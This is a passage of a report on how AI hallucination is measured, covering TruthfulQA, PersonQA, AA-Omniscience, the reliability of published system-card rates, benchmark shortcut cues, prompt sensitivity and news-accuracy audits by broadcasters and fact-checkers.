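Progress still looked slow. Lin and colleagues extended a straight line through the InstructGPT results and estimated that a model with 10^20 parameters, more than 500 million times as many as GPT-3, would score only 48%, compared with 95% for a person. They warned that the line was based on three data points per model and that real progress would probably be faster.

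It was much faster. In 2025 the test's creators said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version with one true and one false option. They also said that even base models now seemed to improve with size, although they were unsure whether this held when models had to write their own answers. Base models still scored well below chatbots of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the improvement. (Scores on the multiple-choice versions have a separate problem, surface cues in the answers, which a later section covers.)

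Other tests have shown similar reversals. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 entries. They named the imitation of undesirable patterns in training text as one of four likely causes. But on several of the winning tasks, performance started to improve again in Google's larger PaLM models. On another task, which tested whether a model would obey an instruction hidden in its input, performance first improved with scale and then got worse. A trend among small models, in either direction, is therefore weak evidence about larger ones.

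### Reasoning models and PersonQA

In April 2025 the trend appeared to reverse. OpenAI's system card for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, showed that both had higher hallucination rates than the older o1 on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about people (OpenAI, 2025). The card also gives results for SimpleQA. The abstention and attempted-question rows below are calculated from the other figures.

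| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA, abstained | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| PersonQA, error rate over attempted questions | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| SimpleQA, right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |

The card describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. But o1's two published figures add up to only 63%, so both are presumably percentages of all questions, with the remaining 37% left unanswered.

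On that reading, o3's hallucination rate was twice o1's mainly because it attempted more questions. Per hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI similarly says that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones. It attributes o4-mini's result to the model's smaller size, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world. It also says that it needs more research to understand the cause.

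The error rate on attempted questions also rose, from 25% to 36%. This does not show that o3 is worse at recalling facts, because a model that abstains less attempts more questions it is unsure about. The SimpleQA difference is also small. The software developer Willison (2025) doubted that the PersonQA result justified dozens of headlines, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test.

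Reasoning training does not have to produce more guessing. On SimpleQA, the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini. Both are OpenAI reasoning models, so something else in o4-mini's training must have caused its guessing. A change in how readily the models answered explains the 2025 results better than a general rule that reasoning causes hallucination.

### AA-Omniscience

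A test of whether newer models hallucinate less has to measure both knowledge and abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis designed to measure both. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, the humanities, software and science. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, which is 24.8.

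An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty. The tested models have no search or other tools, and are told in the prompt that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge model marks each reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, "25" would be a partially correct answer to the coke question.

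The benchmark's main result is a net score from −100 to 100:

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

This is the penalty rule from earlier in the report with p = 1, so a wrong answer cancels out a right one. If A is accuracy and H is what Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate" (the error rate over questions not answered correctly), both written as fractions, the same score is

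net score = 100 × (A − H × (1 − A))

A model can therefore raise its score by getting more questions right or by abstaining more often when it would otherwise be wrong.

In November 2025 only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining from every question. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8.

### Does size help?

Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rises with size among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but hallucination rates do not fall consistently. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the most accurate of these models, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). But Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was only 51%. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, also had a higher net score than other models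 of its size or larger.

Anthropic's models showed a similar pattern. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the company's small, cheap model, got 16% of questions right, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but its hallucination rate was also lower, at 26% compared with 48%.

Larger models can plausibly store more rare facts, which would explain their higher accuracy. Abstention seems to depend more on how a company trains its models. These comparisons mix models from different companies and dates, so they cannot isolate the effect of size, but they do show that a large model can abstain less often than a small one.

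### Scores a year later

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the test in October 2026. It removed the public questions and those that had become too easy to distinguish between models, added new questions and corrected faulty ones. The table shows selected models from both versions. The final column, which gives the error rate over all questions, and the figures marked with an asterisk are calculated.

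| Model | Version | Accuracy | "Hallucination rate" | Net score | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 48% | 4.8 | 31% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | −10* | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 46%* | 36% | 26 | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 86% | 20 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55%* | 50% | 33 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | 65%* | 50% | 48 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 69%* | 46 | 22% |
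| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 46 | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 54 | 5% |

The best net score rose from 4.8 to 54 in a year. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that most models score lower on the new version because it omits the saturated questions. The improvement on a fixed set of questions was therefore probably larger than the difference between these two scores. Part of the improvement had come by spring 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 on the original version.

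Newer models are not consistently better at abstaining, though. OpenAI's hallucination rate rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5, then fell to about 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the new questions. The rate for Anthropic's Opus models fell from 48% to 36%, then rose to 50%. Neither series shows a steady decline, although the last step in each is hard to interpret because the questions changed. The error rate over all questions is more favorable. In the Opus series, it fell from 31% to 20% and then 17%, because accuracy kept rising.

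### Knowing more and abstaining well

GPT-5.5 shows that a model can know a lot and still rarely abstain when it doesn't know the answer. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a news article on its release, reports that it had the highest accuracy on the benchmark at the time, 57%, but ranked third on net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. It got about 37% of all questions wrong, so it abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 6%.

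A model's hallucination rate can also rise because the model has learned more. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. If its successor correctly answers 20 of the questions the first model abstained on, the rate rises to 30/40, or 75%, even though the number of wrong answers is still 30. The hallucination rate rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but on the same figures the share of wrong answers fell from 49% to 37%.

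Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon clearly illustrate the tradeoff between knowledge and caution. Per hundred questions, Fable gets 68 right and 22 wrong, while Argon gets 48 right and 2 wrong. Both have a net score of 46 when each wrong answer subtracts one point. If each wrong answer subtracted two points, Argon would lead by 44 to 24. If it subtracted half a point, Fable would lead by 57 to 47.

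The newest models have continued to improve in knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (mid-November 2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second. As GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1 show, a high accuracy rank does not indicate how often a model will guess.

Google's two most recent models, Argon and the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, have by far the lowest hallucination rates among the leading systems, but published figures for Carbon conflict. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, which ran the test, gives 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, also reports a higher rate for Carbon than for Argon. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon the lowest rate of any model that answers at least 45% of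 questions correctly. The 4.2% is probably Argon's figure, since Argon gets 48% of questions right and fits Voss's description. The figure to use for Carbon is therefore 11%.

Carbon, the newer model, therefore knows more than Argon but also guesses more. Out of every hundred questions, it gets about 10 more right and 2 to 3 more wrong. That makes it the better model unless a wrong answer does roughly four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

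## How far can published hallucination rates be trusted?

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gave two very different hallucination rates for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version. The model made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its responses to realistic ChatGPT prompts, but it answered 40% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly. Both figures can be correct because the tests use different prompts and count errors differently.

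| | Realistic prompts | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 4.8% | 40% |
| Prompts | Typical of ChatGPT conversations | Short, deliberately difficult factual questions |
| Web search | On | Off |
| Grader | Judge model that can search the web | Judge model with an answer key |
| What counts | Responses with at least one major error | Wrong answers, out of all questions |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | No, the prompts are private | Yes, the questions and answers are public |

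The 4.8% is probably closer to what ChatGPT users experience, but outsiders can check only the 40%.

Other figures for GPT-5 vary just as widely. Human Progress's *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, a repost of a news report, says that in OpenAI's LongFact test with browsing, GPT-5 hallucinated in 0.8% of its claims about people or places, compared with 5.1% for o3. The rate is low partly because it counts individual claims instead of whole responses. The article also cites AI researcher Akari Asai, who found that GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access.

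### Rates that change after publication

OpenAI's figure for the same model has also changed between system cards. The original GPT-5 card reported major errors in 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses. *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, AIgazine's news summary of the GPT-5.2 card, gives 7.3% for that model, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Comparing the new model's 5.8% with the original 4.8% would suggest that hallucination had risen since GPT-5, although the newer card shows a fall.

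The size of that fall depends on the metric and on which earlier model is the baseline. GPT-5.2's rate of responses with a major error is 21% lower than GPT-5's and 34% lower than GPT-5.1's. Its rate of incorrect claims is 27% lower than GPT-5's and 47% lower than GPT-5.1's. The headline's 40% is within that range, but a reader who upgraded from GPT-5 should expect a smaller improvement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that OpenAI's datasets and graders change over time. Comparisons within one card are therefore safer than comparisons between cards.

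Even within a single announcement, the published rates can change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The first copies, from the afternoon of September 3, listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from a few hours later listed 2% and 9.4%. By the next evening, OpenAI had restored the original figures.

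OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points" and that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said late changes are not unusual, because the model version and test settings are often still changing just before a launch. But noise of a few points is about as large as Astra's entire rate. Astra's lead over Sol is better supported, since it appears in both sets of figures. Its size is less certain, because Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in one set and a fifth in the other.

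### What the system cards measure

The hallucination section of the Astra card contains only one test. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the newer models respond. It measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the reported error. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

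This test has an advantage over trivia questions because it uses mistakes that mattered enough for someone to report them. But it may favor new models. If some of the reports concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, the test overrepresents the mistakes Sol makes, and Astra could do better on it even if the two models were equally accurate overall.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The 2% and 4.2% figures presumably come from this test, and their precision depends on that number. With 500 conversations, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points either way, while with 5,000 it would be about 0.6 points.

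OpenAI used to publish results that outsiders could check more easily. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for the August and October versions of GPT-5, even though they show a slight decline. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists the user-flagged conversations as its only hallucination test. The best models now answer nearly all of SimpleQA's cleaned-up questions correctly, which is a good reason to move on from it, but outsiders cannot rerun the replacement.

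Anthropic tests a wider range of behavior. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the company measures false statements about the world separately from "input hallucinations" about the material given to the model. It also tests whether the model accepts false premises or gives in when a user pushes back. Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. Like OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol, this result indicates progress within one company's models but not how they compare with a rival's.

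The 72.1% score that Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified is easier to check, because the questions are public and Epoch AI runs the same test. But the score measures accuracy, so it doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

### Conflicts of interest

Many organizations that publish hallucination tests have a stake in the results. Google built the FACTS benchmarks, which test factuality and faithfulness, and its own Gemini models ranked first when the benchmarks came out. This can happen without cheating, because a company that considers a behavior important may both train its models for it and write a test that rewards it.

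Google's first FACTS benchmark, released in December 2024, averages the verdicts of judge models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which reduces the effect of any judge's preference for its own company's answers. Google also keeps some questions private so that developers can't train on them. However, Google also owns Kaggle, the platform that hosts the leaderboard.

Results from other organizations are a better check than a company's own tests, and Google's are mixed. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on AA-Omniscience, so Google's strength in factual recall is not limited to its own tests. But on Vectara's harder documents, Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than Google's small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

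OpenAI's o1-preview likewise led SimpleQA at launch, although the filter on its questions worked against OpenAI's models.

Vectara sells a hallucination detector and software for answering questions from documents, so it benefits when customers worry about hallucination and trust its detector to find it. In its favor, Vectara released a free version of the detector that anyone can test, and its staff helped write the paper that exposed that version's weaknesses.

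### Public and private questions

Artificial Analysis publishes some AA-Omniscience questions and keeps the others private. When it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, it compared 86 models' net scores on the two sets. The correlation was 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower.

This shows that the public questions are not unusually easy. An outsider who runs them should get nearly the same overall results as Artificial Analysis gets from the private set. If models had widely memorized the public answers, their public scores would also have been higher.

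However, the comparison dates from the launch, and Artificial Analysis had removed the old public questions from the new version, so the 86 models had little or no opportunity to train on the new questions. Repeating the comparison in a year, with models trained after October 2026, would test for memorization much better.

A high correlation across many models can also hide a problem with one of them. If the 86 scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, then even with a correlation of 0.991, a typical model's score on one set can differ by about 3 points from the score predicted by the other. That is more than the 2-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison also cannot reveal flaws that both sets share, such as a judge model that is too lenient or an unrepresentative choice of subjects.

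### Passing TruthfulQA without the questions

Models can sometimes pass a test without the knowledge it is supposed to measure. In 2025 Turner and Kurzeja used a simple classifier to pick the right answer in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA 79.6% of the time from the options alone, without the questions. If only one option can be right, two options that mean the same thing must both be wrong. The false options were often variations on one misconception, so the option that differed from the others was often true.

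TruthfulQA's creators replied with evidence that models had not been exploiting this flaw. They also released a version with one true and one false answer to each question, which prevents both tricks.

The new version has a different weakness. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on its 790 pairs of answers, again without the questions. The classifier used six features of each answer:

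- the number of negative words
- whether it opens with a negative
- the rate of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average word length
- the variety of words

It identified the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The number of negative words was the most useful clue, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. That makes sense for a test about misconceptions, where the truth is often that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues also cite Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a small language model on the answers alone and reached 83%.

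These results show that the clues exist, but not that chatbots use them when they take the test. To see whether training on TruthfulQA teaches a system to rely on them, the researchers had a language model write 131 new question-and-answer sets with the clues reversed, so that the false answers were longer and contained the negatives and hedges. A second model and then a person checked that the true and false answers were labeled correctly. The researchers then trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models. After training on the full TruthfulQA, the Llama-3.2-3B classifier was right only 26.7% of the time on the new sets, far worse than guessing. The six-feature classifier got every item wrong. But the Qwen2.5-3B classifier was right 58.8% of the time, so not all the classifiers depended heavily on the clues.

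Namjoo and colleagues then made a cleaner version of the test. Their program repeatedly removed the pair that most strongly reinforced the pattern and retrained the classifier, then finally restored any pairs it could without exceeding a set limit. The classifier was right on only 52.2% of the 476 remaining pairs.

The cleaned test ranked 14 open models in much the same order as the full one, with a correlation of 0.915. Random sets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set, so the clues don't seem to have distorted the rankings much. But the 14 models range from the tiny distilgpt2 to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so this is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, which are much closer in ability.

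Some other hallucination tests have worse problems. In HaluEval QA, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a program could score very well by choosing the shorter answer. Another benchmark, HaluBench, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, so it has the same flaw.

### Asking the same question differently

A model's benchmark score can stay stable even when its answers to individual questions change. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, varying the prompt but not the questions, for example by shuffling the order of the options. They measured how often a model's choice changed between at least two of the prompts, and they call the general pattern "prompt multiplicity".

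On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy stayed close to 29% under every prompt, but its answer changed on 52% of the questions. It gained about as many correct answers as it lost. On TruthfulQA, its answers changed on only 23% of the questions, although its accuracy was lower, at 20%. Most of its errors there persisted across prompts, as one would expect if it had learned common misconceptions from its training text.

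A user can often expose a random error by asking again in different words, but a persistent error comes back each time. In one Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease, Llama3-8B switched between drugs when the options were shuffled. The version trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Ganesh and colleagues found that methods for detecting hallucinations mostly detect inconsistency, so they would tend to miss the second model's mistake.

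The 52% doesn't estimate how often a current chatbot changes its answer. A question counts as changed if any two prompts disagree, so trying more prompts can only raise the figure. The models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026, and a model that is mostly guessing will be inconsistent. The researchers also inferred each choice from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, instead of having it write an answer. More generally, a steady average doesn't mean that individual answers are dependable.

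### Checks on chatbots that people use

Some outside groups test finished chatbots instead of models under laboratory conditions. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists grade more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists checked accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether the chatbot separated opinion from fact.

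The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that almost half of the answers had at least one significant problem. According to Germany's international broadcaster DW, which took part, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. On DW's own questions, 53% of answers had a significant problem and 29% had an accuracy problem.

An entirely true answer with a missing source could count towards the EBU's "almost half", so that figure is not a hallucination rate. The 20% is closer to one, but it includes outdated information as well as invented facts. Both the 20% and GPT-5's 4.8% count whole responses, but they can't be compared directly because the EBU's questions were all about news, which changes quickly, and journalists applied their own standards for a major error. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since chatbots compete with them for readers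 and viewers.

In 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a more recent check, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. There were five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. The staff graded repeated responses to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

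Full Fact calls the results mixed. The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive political questions. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied throughout it. Repeating the questions daily is a good way to test consistency, but 22 questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general.

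SimpleQA could not have found most of these failures, because each of its questions has a single, unchanging answer. Voter ID rules differ between parts of the UK and can change. A model could therefore answer nearly every SimpleQA question correctly and still give someone in Belfast the rules for London.
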